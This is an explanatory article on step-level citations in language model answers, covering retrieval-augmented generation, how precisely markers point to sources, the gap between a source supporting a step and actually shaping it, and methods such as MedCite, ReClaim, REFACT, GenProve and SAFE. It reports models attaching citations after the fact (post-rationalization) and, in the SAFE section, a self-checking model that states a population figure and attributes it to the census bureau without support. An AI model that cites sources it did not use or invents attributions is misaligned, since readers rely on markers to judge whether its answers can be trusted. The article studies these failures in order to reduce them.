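# Step-level citations in language model answers: what they let a reader check and where they mislead

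## What a step-level citation is

A step-level citation is a source marker, usually a number in square brackets, that a language model attaches to one step of its reasoning. Without outside help, the model relies on what training has left in its numerical weights, and nobody can trace a statement to its source by inspecting those weights. Developers therefore give many models documents to work from, and the markers link parts of the answer to those documents. A doctor who reads a cited answer about a drug can, in principle, open the source behind each step and compare the two.

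### Retrieved documents and source markers

The usual arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds documents and the model writes its answer with their text in its input. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) built the original version from two parts, a retriever and a generator. The retriever converts the question and each of 21 million 100-word Wikipedia passages into vectors (lists of numbers). It ranks the passages by the inner product of their vectors with the question's vector, which tends to be large when the two texts cover the same subject, and keeps the top few. The generator receives the question joined to a retrieved passage and writes the answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. The paper describes the generator's parameters and the document index as two memories that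 work together. People can inspect and replace the documents, but both memories contribute to the same sentence, and the finished sentence doesn't show which one a given word came from.

Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, that standard RAG has no built-in way of referring back to the documents it retrieves. Developers therefore have to add one. Commonly, the system numbers the documents and instructs the model to cite them by number, and the model writes those numbers into its answer the same way it writes the words. In the search agents that Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examine in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, a marker with the number N points to the Nth document in the retrieved pool. Software can turn that number into a working link even if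 no person or program has compared the document with the sentence that cites it.

The practice began partly as a way to help people grade models' answers. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. Whenever the model issued a "quote" command, the browser stored the extract with its page title and domain name, and the model later composed its answer from these extracts. Human raters could then judge accuracy without researching every question themselves. In one sample answer, on why some words count as "bad", markers 2 and 3 both lead to the same public radio page, so an answer could have more markers than sources. A few months later Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, presented DeepMind's GopherCite, which supported its answers with quotes. The system kept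 these verbatim by restricting the model's output to exact text from the document while it was quoting.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, the first benchmark (a shared test) to score citations in model answers automatically. Bing Chat and Perplexity were already giving the public answers with web references by then. In ALCE's basic set-up, the prompt contains numbered passages and the model cites them by putting bracketed numbers after its sentences.

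### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a model whether a patient with a kidney filtration rate of 38 should take the standard dose of a certain drug. The filtration rate is roughly the volume of fluid, in millilitres, that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, and a low rate can mean that a drug stays in the body for longer. The search returns two documents:

- **Source 1 (invented):** a handbook entry, which states that the kidneys clear the drug.
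- **Source 2 (invented):** a report of a trial in patients with a rate below 30, for whom halving the dose was right.

The model answers in four steps:

- **Step 1:** The kidneys clear the drug [1].
- **Step 2:** Halving the dose was right in a trial of patients with a rate below 30 [2].
- **Step 3:** This patient's rate is 38. (This comes from the question and has no marker.)
- **Step 4:** So halve the dose [2].

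The last marker is a problem because Source 2 does not give sufficient reason to halve this patient's dose, though half may turn out to be right. Within the example, Source 2 exists, concerns the right drug and contains the adjustment that step 4 recommends. But the trial had no patients with a rate of 38, so it leaves open whether such a patient needs half the dose, the full dose or something in between.

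### Where a marker sits and how much it points to

How much searching a marker saves depends on its position in the answer and on how much source text it points to. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two, since a marker can sit on a single phrase and still point to an entire book.

| Marker attached to | The kidney answer in this form | What the reader still has to find |
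|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | Both sources in a list at the end | Which source, if any, belongs to each step |
| Paragraph | Both numbers at the end of the paragraph | The same, but only within that paragraph |
| Sentence or step | Numbers after each sentence or step | Which number belongs to which claim, if there are several |
| Part of a sentence | A number after each claim inside the sentence | The full claim, if the marked words are only a fragment |

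With a bare list, a reader of the kidney answer has to consider eight pairings of its four steps and two sources, with nothing to show that step 3 came from the question. In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an analysis of AI health information, Peng and Feng (2026) distinguish such a list from traceability, by which they mean that a reader can follow a particular claim to its evidence.

A step is often a single sentence, but a model can also put several steps in one sentence: "Because the kidneys clear the drug and half the dose was right in a trial, this patient should take half [1][2]." That sentence holds two facts and a conclusion, and the markers at its end seem to cover all three. For this reason, Cao and Wang (2024), in *Verifiable Generation with Subsentence-Level Fine-Grained Citations*, argue for markers inside the sentence instead of sentence-level ones. Berchansky, Fleischer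 and colleagues (2024), in *CoTAR*, call the finest level the span level. At that level, the marked words are copied directly from the passage, so a program can confirm the copying with a text search.

A citation marker can also cover too little text to check on its own. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) includes an answer about penguins in which one marker follows the word "tallest". Readers can't check that word alone against a document, so they first have to reconstruct the claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

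Step-level marking can also happen inside the reasoning. In *REFACT* (2026), a method for step-by-step reasoning from supplied facts, a teacher model restates a fact at the point where a step uses it and encloses the restatement in a numbered evidence tag. The restatement can range from a name to a fragment of a paragraph. The tags are numbered in order of appearance, whereas the markers in Zhao and colleagues' agents give a document's position in a pool.

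Citations most often point to a whole document. Schreieder and colleagues found that 43% of the papers in their survey cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs, 12% cite sentences and 2% cite tokens. Gao and colleagues chose 100-word passages for ALCE partly because people can verify them more easily than the entire web pages that Bing Chat cited. If the marker on step 4 opens a thirty-page trial report, the reader has to search it for the line about who took part. An interface can shorten that search. In *Attribution Gradients* (2025), a reader first sees short excerpts from the cited paper, and a button then opens the PDF at the relevant passage and highlights it.

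However, a citation's target can be too narrow. Wang and colleagues argue that a single sentence is often not enough evidence, because its meaning depends on the sentences around it. If Source 2 gave its result in one sentence and the limit of 30 in another, a reader whose marker led only to the result would miss the limit, which undermines step 4.

### Evidence steps and inference steps

Steps 1 and 2 of the kidney answer are evidence steps, which state facts that a document could contain. Step 3 repeats a number from the question, so its source is the person asking. Step 4 is an inference step, which draws a conclusion from earlier steps and may not appear in any document.

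The distinction has a close precedent in research on chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out to reach an answer. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, a dataset in which human annotators labelled every reasoning step. They marked whether a step brings in knowledge that needs an outside source (an "attribution step"), follows from the steps before it (a "logical step"), or does both. They checked attribution steps against a passage, and logical steps against the question and the preceding steps, assuming that the outside facts in those steps were correct.

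Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with an answer that puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The first step is factually wrong because the Texas figure is incorrect, but the conclusion is still logically correct because it follows from the two figures. When a step both states a fact and draws an inference, annotators judge each part as if the other were correct.

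A marker on an evidence step has a clear meaning, but on an inference step it could mean either that the source contains the conclusion or only that it contains one of the premises. Source 2 contains a premise of step 4, that half the dose was correct below 30, but not the conclusion. The conclusion also depends on the premise that the dose that was correct below 30 is also correct at 38, a factual claim that neither source contains and the model never wrote down. If step 4 had ended with "from steps 2 and 3" instead of its marker, the reader would at least have known to compare the 30 with the 38.

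Some sound conclusions have no passage to cite. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. To support this with quotations, a model would have to go through the occupations of every president. One response is to forbid such steps. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) describes a system that checks reasoning while a model is still producing it. Each step must express a single relation between two entities, and the supplied passages must explicitly support both the entities and the relation. Read literally, that rule would correctly reject step 4 of the kidney answer, but it would also reject a valid conclusion that no passage states explicitly.

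### Three questions to ask of a marker

There are three tests for a citation marker on a step: whether the source exists, whether it supports the step, and whether the model used it. A marker can pass any one of them without passing all three.

The first is the easiest to settle. Models without retrieval sometimes make up titles and authors or give dead links, and Wallat and colleagues regard these fabricated references as relatively easy to spot. If the documents are numbered, a program can check that each marker refers to a document in the pool. Zhao and colleagues begin their evaluation with a slightly stronger test, checking whether a central claim cites an existing document on a relevant topic. The marker on step 4 would pass it. Their later tests check whether the cited sources support the claim and whether the answer goes beyond what the evidence allows.

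The second question is whether the cited passage supports the step, meaning that the passage, read alone, justifies it. Support is judged for one step and one passage at a time, so a document can support one step but not another. Source 2 fully supports step 2, which only reports the trial, but it does not support step 4. Peng and Feng treat a source's fit with the user's own situation as a separate question. That distinction doesn't matter for step 4, because the step is about this patient and a trial that included no patients like this one cannot justify it.

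A cited source can also support a claim that is false. When GopherCite was asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page that mentions the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues report that raters marked the answer as supported, though it is literally false.

The third question is how the text came about, which a reader cannot determine by comparing the answer with the source. Wallat and colleagues give the example of the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", with a marker to a document that confirms it. The model may have taken the fact from the document, or it may have produced the fact from its parameters and then attached a document that seemed to fit, which they call post-rationalization. The words and the marker are the same in both cases. Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite to give answers that agree with its quotes, but acknowledged that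 they did not try to guarantee that a quote was the reason for the answer. A citation is faithful if its source both supports the step (the second question) and influenced the model as it wrote (the third).

Those two tests could well give opposite results in the kidney answer. Many texts about a common drug mention that the kidneys clear it, so a model might write step 1 from its parameters and add a good marker afterwards. In step 4, the model may have taken the idea of halving the dose from Source 2, in which case the marker would accurately show where the recommendation came from, even though the recommendation is unjustified.

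## What a citation can and cannot show about a step

To keep support and influence apart, Wallat and colleagues wrote a formal definition of a faithful citation.

### The definition of a faithful citation

Let *s* be a statement in the answer and *A* the set of documents that the system retrieved. A citation pairs *s* with a document *a*. The pair is faithful if three conditions hold:

- *a* belongs to *A*;
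- *a* supports *s*;
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

Earlier evaluations concentrated on support, which Wallat and colleagues treat as necessary but not sufficient. In the full version of their capital-of-Germany example, the model cites two documents. Document 1 states that Berlin is the capital, while Document 2 only praises the city's night-life. The marker to Document 1 looks the same whether the model took the fact from it or already had the answer. Support and influence can combine in four ways:

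| | The document affected the statement | The document did not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| **It supports the statement** | Document 1, if the model took the fact from it: faithful | Document 1, if the model already had the answer and found a match: correct but post-rationalized |
| **It does not support the statement** | A document that the model drew on but that does not contain the statement: unfaithful despite its influence | Document 2, if the model cited it because the word "Berlin" appears there: wrong and post-rationalized |

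Step 4 of the kidney answer belongs in the lower left cell if Source 2 led the model to halve the dose.

The causal condition is harder to establish than the other two. Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from it. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the statement should change, or the model should use other evidence or its own parameters. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citation marker should stay in place as long as the answer stays the same. A faithful citation should pass both tests, but passing them does not prove a citation is faithful.

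*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) measures influence by deleting one piece of information, keeping everything else fixed, and sampling the answer again several times. On this measure, a document that reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway has no influence. Most models would presumably still name Berlin without Document 1, so the test would count the document as non-influential even in a run where the model took the fact from it. The paper acknowledges this by calling its measure one of dependence, not of internal reliance. The two are most likely to differ on facts that a model learned well in training.

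Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Its decision to add a citation marker depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. They suggest that the model may make this decision in parallel with producing the answer. This remains a hypothesis because they studied only one model and did not trace how it arrived at the answer.

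The documents a model cites may also differ from the ones that influence its output. In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood were both American, and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. Removing the ten retrieved documents one at a time showed that one cited document had only a weak effect, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the set of citations.

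### Four requirements for a good citation

Faithfulness is one of four requirements that Wallat and colleagues propose. The others are correctness, their word for support; appropriateness, which means a citation is relevant and meaningful; and comprehensiveness, which means the citations cover all the key points of the answer.

They illustrate two of these with a question about how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The model answers that in the novel *The Choice*, Gabby is in a coma for three months. It puts two markers on "novel" and three on the title, which the question already contained, and none on "three months". The five markers are of little use, and the fact the reader asked for has no source. An evaluation that averages over markers could still give this answer a high score.

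Step 4 of the kidney answer contains the recommendation, so the answer is not comprehensive if it gives no grounds for that step, but a marker to Source 2 is not correct there. A developer who rewarded models only for covering every step could end up encouraging incorrect markers like that one.

### Why supported steps can lead to an unsupported conclusion

An answer can have good support for every fact it states and still reach an unjustified conclusion. For example, the kidney answer's conclusion in step 4 is unjustified because the trial included no patients with a rate of 38.

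Suppose the model had included a step stating the missing premise, that the dose for patients below 30 is also right at 38. The conclusion would then follow from the steps before it. The advice would be no safer, but the reader would know what to look up, and an ordinary check of sources would show that neither one supports the new step.

*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) makes a similar distinction in formal logic. It tests whether each step follows from its cited premises separately from whether the derivation establishes its final target. A derivation can reach the target even though one of its steps does not follow from the premises it cites.

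Jacovi and colleagues count a reasoning chain as correct only if every relevant step is correct. In the main part of their 2024 dataset, which contains answers from older models, annotators accepted 1,063 of 1,250 logical steps (85%), but only 200 of the 1,002 answers met this standard. Part of the gap comes from factual steps for which the search found no supporting Wikipedia paragraph, though these steps may still be true.

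Small risks of error also accumulate along a chain. If each step is right with probability 0.95 and the errors are independent, the probability that all the steps are right is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, for five steps, about 0.60 for ten, and about 0.36 for twenty. The final answer may be true somewhat more often than the whole chain is right, since a faulty chain can reach a true conclusion by luck.

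Errors in a cited answer are often not independent, because several steps may rely on the same document. If all five errors always occurred together, the probability that every step is right would rise to 0.95. If no two errors ever occurred in the same answer, it would fall to 0.75, since each step would account for a separate 5% of failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the general rule that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion (one minus its probability) cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. With five premises at 0.95, the conclusion therefore has a probability of at least 0.75, however the errors are correlated.

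Positive correlation makes a fully correct answer more likely, but it also makes the failures worse. A single bad document can make all five steps wrong, and their consistency is then no evidence that they are true.

A step that the conclusion does not need can be left out of the calculation. If one of the five steps is only background, the probability that the other four are right is about 0.81. Sometimes either of two steps is enough, for example if they report separate studies. With three necessary steps, one such pair and independent errors, the probability that the conclusion is supported is about 0.86. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a refined version of the sum rule in which an unneeded premise has a weight of zero and each member of such a pair has a weight of one half.

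Step 1 of the kidney answer is arguably background. It explains why the filtration rate matters, but the recommendation to halve the dose comes from the trial. The citation marker on step 1 therefore makes the answer look better sourced without adding much support for the recommendation. The sum rule also sets no lower bound for step 4, because the rule only applies to valid arguments and step 4 does not follow from the steps before it.

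### What a supporting passage leaves open

A step that its source fully supports can still be wrong, because the source can be wrong. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) say in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that one supporting source is enough to take a claim as true when the collection it comes from is up to date, trustworthy and free of contradictions. An open web search does not guarantee these conditions.

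Step 2 of the kidney answer reports the trial in source 2 accurately, but the trial may have been too small or badly run, or a later trial may have overturned its result. The trial may also be sound and current but not apply to this patient, which is the fault already found in step 4. Peng and Feng list study design, currency, population and institutional authority among the things a reader needs to judge whether a source is adequate. A link alone shows none of these, though the linked document may.

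A source can also give a one-sided picture of the research. Suppose that four other trials found the full dose safe below 30, and that the system retrieved or cited only the one that favoured halving it. Step 2 would still be true, but a reader could not discover the omission by reading Source 2. Worledge and colleagues note that a claim about how well a drug works might need support from all the relevant studies. To find out whether the cited study is typical, the reader has to search beyond the answer's sources.

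Extra citation markers help only if their sources are independent. Two news articles about the same trial count as one piece of evidence. Peng and Feng raise the same concern about asking several AI systems, which may draw on overlapping sources and so agree without confirming one another. They add that there is little direct evidence on how much this happens in consumer health information.

### Whether faithfulness matters to a reader

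If Source 1 states that the kidneys clear the drug, a doctor who has read it may not care where the model got the sentence. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which examines how explanations help people who take advice from AI, argues that for a single isolated decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets the person verify the advice. People often solve a problem by intuition and work out a justification afterwards, which can help someone else check the answer even though it does not describe how they found it. A list of all the weights in a large linear model would faithfully describe how it makes a prediction, but nobody could use the list to check whether the prediction is right.

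Worledge and colleagues distinguish corroborative sources, which support an output, from contributive sources, which influenced it. The same documents would corroborate a sentence whichever model wrote it. On this view, a reader can use them to check the claim without knowing how the model produced it.

In line with this view, *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) recommends that high-stakes uses such as healthcare and law start with systems that draft the answer first and attach or check the citations afterwards. On the ALCE benchmark, the paper's advanced system of this kind included 75% of the expected citations, compared with 37% for its counterpart that cited while writing. Wallat and colleagues, however, regard citations attached afterwards as unfaithful by design. Their formal definition is slightly more lenient, because it concerns the document's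 effect on the statement and not how the system chose the marker. If the model had a document in view while drafting, and a later pass happened to cite that document, the citation could meet all three conditions, though the procedure would not ensure this.

One reason to care about faithfulness is that most readers do not open the sources. Peng and Feng suggest that when checking takes a lot of effort, citations may work as a "stopping cue", a reason to look no further. van Dort and Heuss are especially concerned about people who depend on AI for information and lack the expertise to judge the documents. A marker is useful to a reader who never opens the source only if its presence or absence is evidence of whether the step is right.

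Suppose a system answers a hundred questions about drugs, and its documents contain nothing relevant to ten of them. If the model attached markers only to statements it had drawn from a document, those ten answers would have none, which would warn the reader. Wallat and colleagues want a model that answers from its parameters to cite itself or leave the marker out. But if the system attaches a marker wherever it finds similar words, many of the ten could get one too, whether or not they are correct, and the reader could not use the markers to tell where the model is likely to be wrong.

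Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found evidence of such matching by planting words from a model's answer in other passages. They conclude that, in their setting, a marker shows where a reader can find the words of an answer, not where the answer came from. They also concede that a model that cites a passage containing the planted words may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

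This argument is stronger against loose word-matching than against a careful check of support. A system that added a marker only after confirming that the passage supports the step would also leave those ten answers unmarked, even if they had all come from the model's parameters. A strict check of support can therefore give readers much of the warning they want from faithfulness.

A citation cannot show how the model will behave when the documents change. If a hospital replaces an outdated handbook entry, a statement that depended on the old entry should change, while one that came from the model's parameters may stay the same. *In Search of Verifiability* accepts that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI system can do, and limits its argument to isolated decisions.

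Support therefore matters more than faithfulness to a reader who has one decision to make, opens the source and can judge it. Worledge and colleagues likewise list question answering and fact-checking as uses that need corroborative sources. Faithfulness matters more to people deciding how far to rely on a system across many answers, and to auditors who must establish what an answer was based on.

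Developers tracing an error need both. Worledge and colleagues explain that a source can influence an output without being related to its meaning, so removing that source may not correct the mistake. They reserve the word "contributive" for training data, but *ContextCite* (2024) applies the distinction to the text in a model's input, including retrieved documents. If the recommendation in step 4 came from Source 2, a developer might fix it by adding a trial that covers patients with a rate of 38. But if it came from the model's parameters, the model might keep recommending half the dose even with the new trial in its input.

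## How models are made to cite each step

The simplest way to get citations is to ask the model for them. More elaborate methods search for sources again after the model has answered, make the model copy out a source before it writes the claim, or have a second model check each step. Each of these prevents some citation errors but not others.

### Asking for markers in the prompt

The prompt contains numbered passages and an instruction to put a marker after every sentence, often with a few finished examples. The model can still put [2] after a sentence that only passage 1 supports, or leave a sentence without a marker.

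*MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tried the same request without any passages, asking three models to answer yes-or-no biomedical questions and cite the literature from memory. Two small models, Llama-3-8B and the medical model UltraMedical, gave references that were wrong, invented or badly formatted. OpenAI's GPT-4o formatted its references properly, but all dated from before 2018.

When the prompt includes numbered passages to cite, the sources exist, but they often didn't fully support the model's statements. GPT-4o's citation recall (the share of statements that the cited documents fully support) was 53.9%, and its citation precision (the share of citations that contribute some support) was 57.3%. Llama-3-8B reached 35.4% and 38.7%. Both models are now old, so these figures are more useful for comparing methods than for judging current products.

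The CoTAR prompt has the model list the relevant material from each passage before it answers, which can improve its citations. Berchansky and colleagues found that when GPT-4 cited in whole sentences, first summarising in sentences how each passage answered the question raised its average citation score from 75.8 to 79.1. When it cited copied spans, listing the spans first raised the score from 77.8 to 81.9. When it only had to cite whole passages, every kind of list lowered the score slightly, perhaps because such a broad task gains little from extra planning.

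### Finding sources after the answer

A system can also let the model answer first and look for sources later. It splits the answer into statements, uses each statement as a search query, and has a model choose which results to attach. The sources are real because they come from an existing collection. MedCite, for example, searches 24.6 million documents from the medical database PubMed.

The weakness is that the search finds text resembling whatever the model wrote, so Source 2 in the kidney example would match "halve the dose" well.

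Citation recall and precision measure support, not correctness, and Wang and colleagues' MedCite results show that a model can do much better on one than the other. Llama-3-8B got 71.4% of the yes-or-no questions right when answering from memory and 82.9% when given retrieved documents, but its citation recall fell from 59.1% to 49.0% and its precision from 52.9% to 42.8%. On a second set of questions, PubMedQA, GPT-4o answered from memory and was right only 50.6% of the time, while its citations had a recall of 75.9% and a precision of 82.4%.

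MedCite therefore combines the two approaches in a double pass:

1. The system searches with the question and gives the results to the model.
2. The model answers and cites those documents as it writes.
3. The system searches again with each statement, and a language model picks out the documents that support it.
4. The system merges both sets of citations and removes duplicates.

For GPT-4o on the first set of questions, the methods compare as follows:

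| Method | Correct answers | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing retrieved documents while writing | 92.6% | 53.9% | 57.3% |
| Answering from memory, then searching | 87.7% | 79.6% | 81.0% |
| MedCite's double pass | 92.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |

Part of the rise in recall may come simply from citing more documents. Recall measures whether all the documents cited for a statement together support it, so extra citations are unlikely to lower it, though they give the reader more to open. The rise in precision is harder to explain this way.

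The second search also needs a different search engine than the first. For a claim about the peptide chlorotoxin, a retriever that matched by meaning returned a document on a different toxin, calitoxin. Matching by keywords raised citation recall from 65.9% to 77.5% in a comparison with Llama-3-8B.

Language models did the scoring in these tests. The best automatic judge of recall reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 against medical doctors, compared with 0.83 between the doctors themselves (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A gap of a few points between methods is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

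### Writing the source before the claim

*Ground Every Sentence* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReClaim, a method that writes each reference before the claim it supports. Each reference consists of sentences copied from the passages. One fine-tuned model writes the references, using the question, the passages and everything written so far. A second fine-tuned model writes the claims, using only the references and claims already written, so it cannot take a fact from a passage that no reference quotes.

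A constraint on the reference model makes the copying exact. A program first splits the passages into sentences and stores them in a prefix tree, where sentences that begin alike share a branch until they diverge. While writing a reference, the model may only choose a next token that continues one of the branches. For example, if two sentences in the passages begin with "The kidneys", one continuing with "clear" and the other with "also", the model can write only "clear" or "also" after those two words. When it reaches the end of a sentence, it either copies another one or hands over to the claim model.

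With the constraint, every reference matched its source. When Xia and colleagues prompted a model to copy without the constraint, about 72% of references matched.

The claims have no such guarantee. When both models were versions of Llama-3-8B, the references supported 86.0% of claims, as measured by an entailment check, which automatically judges whether one text implies another. A single fine-tuned model that saw all the passages throughout scored 62.4%, below the 78.0% that the same model scored when prompted with three examples. Most of the improvement seems to come from hiding the passages from the claim model. Hiding them also makes the cited text more likely to have influenced the claim, though the claim model can still draw on what it learned in training.

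ReClaim's fixed alternation between copied sentences and steps suits evidence steps better than inference steps. Step 4 of the kidney answer is based on steps 2 and 3, but the format would require a copied sentence before it, most likely the trial result.

With *REFACT*'s evidence tags, the model itself decides when its reasoning needs a copied fact. Two small Qwen3 models learn this by imitating the teacher model, Google's Gemini. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the small models with a weighted sum of four rewards:

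- **Format:** the evidence tags are complete and properly matched.
- **Accuracy:** the final answer is correct.
- **Traceability:** the restated text appears among the facts that the dataset marks as evidence for the question.
- **Answerability:** a separate model can reach the correct answer from the restated facts alone.

The answerability reward targets the fault in step 4. The two kidney sources do not give enough information to determine the dose, so the step should earn no reward for answerability.

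*REFACT* reports that the larger model's average answer score was 57.5 when trained with the format and accuracy rewards. Adding a traceability reward lowered the score to 56.5, so rewarding the model for copying genuine evidence did not by itself make the evidence useful. Adding an answerability reward as well raised the score to 58.4. The fully trained model restated an average of 7 facts per answer, down from 22 before training, and its choices agreed better with the evidence annotators had marked.

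REFACT rewards traceability during training but has no counterpart to ReClaim's prefix tree, so a trained model can still misquote. None of the four rewards tests whether a restated fact changed the answer, which would require an intervention.

### Saying how the source was used

*GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model write one or more triples after each sentence, each with a document number, a sentence number and a relation. The relation is "quotation", "compression" (a summary of the source) or "inference". In principle, a reader could glance at the quotations and save most of the checking time for the inferences.

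A reader can't assume that a sentence labeled "quotation" is word for word, or that one labeled "inference" goes beyond the cited sentence. In the paper's opening example, the model writes that Henry VIII tried to end his marriage because he had no male heir and labels the sentence a quotation, although the source words it differently. It labels a sentence about personal motives and political ambitions an inference, although that sentence closely paraphrases its source.

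Wei and colleagues built a training dataset of questions, documents and long answers. GPT-4o proposed the triples, annotators screened them, and three experts checked the support and the labels. The fine-tuning stage uses 12,540 of these examples to adjust the weights of Qwen3-8B so that the reference answers, with their triples, become more probable. This mainly teaches the model the format, so the next stage does not need to teach it.

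The reinforcement stage uses another 5,256 examples. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score is a weighted sum of two rewards, R = αR_content + βR_provenance, where α and β are the weights.

The content reward is the average score of the sentences in the model's answer. To score each sentence, the program finds the most similar sentence in the reference answer. If their similarity is at least 0.45, the model's sentence gets a score based on the word sequences the two share. Otherwise it gets zero.

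The provenance reward starts from the reference answer, so a model cannot improve its score by leaving out whatever is hard to cite. For each reference sentence, the program finds the closest sentence by the model. If the similarity is at least 0.50, it compares their triples using

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's triples that are correct and R is the share of the reference triples that the model reproduced. Suppose the reference has (document 0, sentence 1, quotation) and (document 2, sentence 2, inference). A model that gets the first right but labels the second "compression" has one match out of two, so P, R and F1 are all 0.5. The wrong label costs as much as a wrong source. In one error that the paper prints, the model found the right sentences about the $44 billion price of Twitter but put the wrong relation on them.

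This reward measures agreement with one set of annotations. Another sentence that supported the claim equally well would earn nothing.

Fine-tuning brought most of the improvement in citations, raising the provenance score from 32.5 to 50.5. Reinforcement learning then raised it only to 51.2, but did more for the answer as a whole, raising a judging model's mark from 2.62 to 3.14 on a five-point scale. When Wei and colleagues removed the content reward, the provenance score rose to 60.3 but the text matched the reference answers much less closely, so there is a trade-off between provenance and content. The finished model still misses many of the expected triples, particularly those for inferences.

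### Checking each step before the next

In the methods so far, one bad step can mislead all the steps after it. Kwon and colleagues' SAFE tries to catch it early, with a loop between a generator and a separate verifier:

1. The generator proposes one step. It may extract one fact from one named passage, draw one conclusion from earlier steps, or give the final answer.
2. The verifier reads the question, the passages and the steps so far. It returns an error category or a pass, a diagnosis, and guidance on what to do next.
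3. If the step passes, the generator continues from it. If it fails, the generator rewrites it with the help of the guidance, with a limit of three retries.
4. The loop ends with a final answer or after ten steps.

Because conclusions can rest on earlier steps alone, SAFE is less strict in practice than its rule about explicit support suggests.

The verifier looks for four categories of error, in this order:

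| Category | What counts as an error | A possible case in the kidney answer |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Repetition, detours, or further steps after the answer is clear | Stating again that the kidneys clear the drug |
| Attribution | A fact that the passages lack or contradict, a skipped link, or overlooked evidence | Reporting that the trial included patients with a rate below 45 |
| Logical | A conclusion that does not follow from the earlier steps | Halving the dose at a rate of 38 |
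| Final answer | An answer that the chain of steps does not lead to | Naming the trial when the question was about a dose |

In one of Kwon and colleagues' examples, the question is whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. The generator cited a passage about Eden, New York, and placed Lake Eden there. The generator checked this step itself and accepted it. SAFE's verifier marked the step as contradictory and pointed to another passage, which places Lake Eden in Alberta, Canada.

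Kwon and colleagues tested five small generators on 3,000 questions that require facts from several passages. SAFE raised average accuracy from 76.7% without checking to 85.6% (the paper reports the gain as 8.8 points). When the generators checked themselves, average accuracy fell to 75.2%. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, but its accuracy also fell with self-checking when a different model graded the answers. Compared with the better of no checking and self-checking for each generator, SAFE raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points.

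Self-checking can lead a model away from its sources. One question was about the 1900 population of Arizona's second-largest city, which was Tucson according to the passages. The self-checking model switched to Phoenix, failed to find the figure in the passages, and generated an instruction to look elsewhere. It then gave a number and attributed it to the census bureau.

The verifier rejects steps and also guides the generator on how to fix them. Gemma-3-12B reached 81.9% accuracy when it received only a diagnosis of each error, and 85.5% when it received guidance without a diagnosis. With SAFE, the five generators rose from between 66% and 81% to between 84% and 87%. The verifier's guidance may largely determine the final accuracy of weaker models. If so, part of the gain comes from adding a second, specially trained solver. Kwon and colleagues also found gains of about three points for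 two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, on a smaller sample of 300 questions.

The tests favoured the method because the passages always contained the necessary evidence and Kwon and colleagues had first removed questions that their method could not verify. In a separate test with one essential passage missing, accuracy averaged 44.9%, rising to 85.8% when the verifier could write a search query for the missing information. The accuracy figures measure final answers, not the share of steps that the passages support.

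### Quotes that software can match

Verbatim quotes are much easier to check, since a text search can confirm them. *Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the titles and abstracts of 200 randomized cancer trials. Three models had to decide whether each trial admitted patients with localized disease, metastatic disease or both, and they could abstain. They gave only a label in one condition and added a supporting quote in the other. Software then compared the quote with the abstract, ignoring differences in spacing.

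The requirement made every model answer somewhat less often, and its effect on accuracy varied:

| Model | Coverage, label only | Coverage, label and quote | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 84.3% | Slightly higher |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 92.8% | Slightly higher |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 94.5% | Lower |

Depending on the model, 83.3% to 91.2% of runs produced a quote that matched the abstract. A judging model rated the quote as supporting the label in only 48.0% to 78.8% of the answers that came with evidence. A string match catches invented or altered wording, but it doesn't show whether the quote justifies the answer. When Windisch and colleagues kept only the answers that passed the judge, accuracy rose and coverage fell further. This could suit a team that can send the remaining trials to a human reader.

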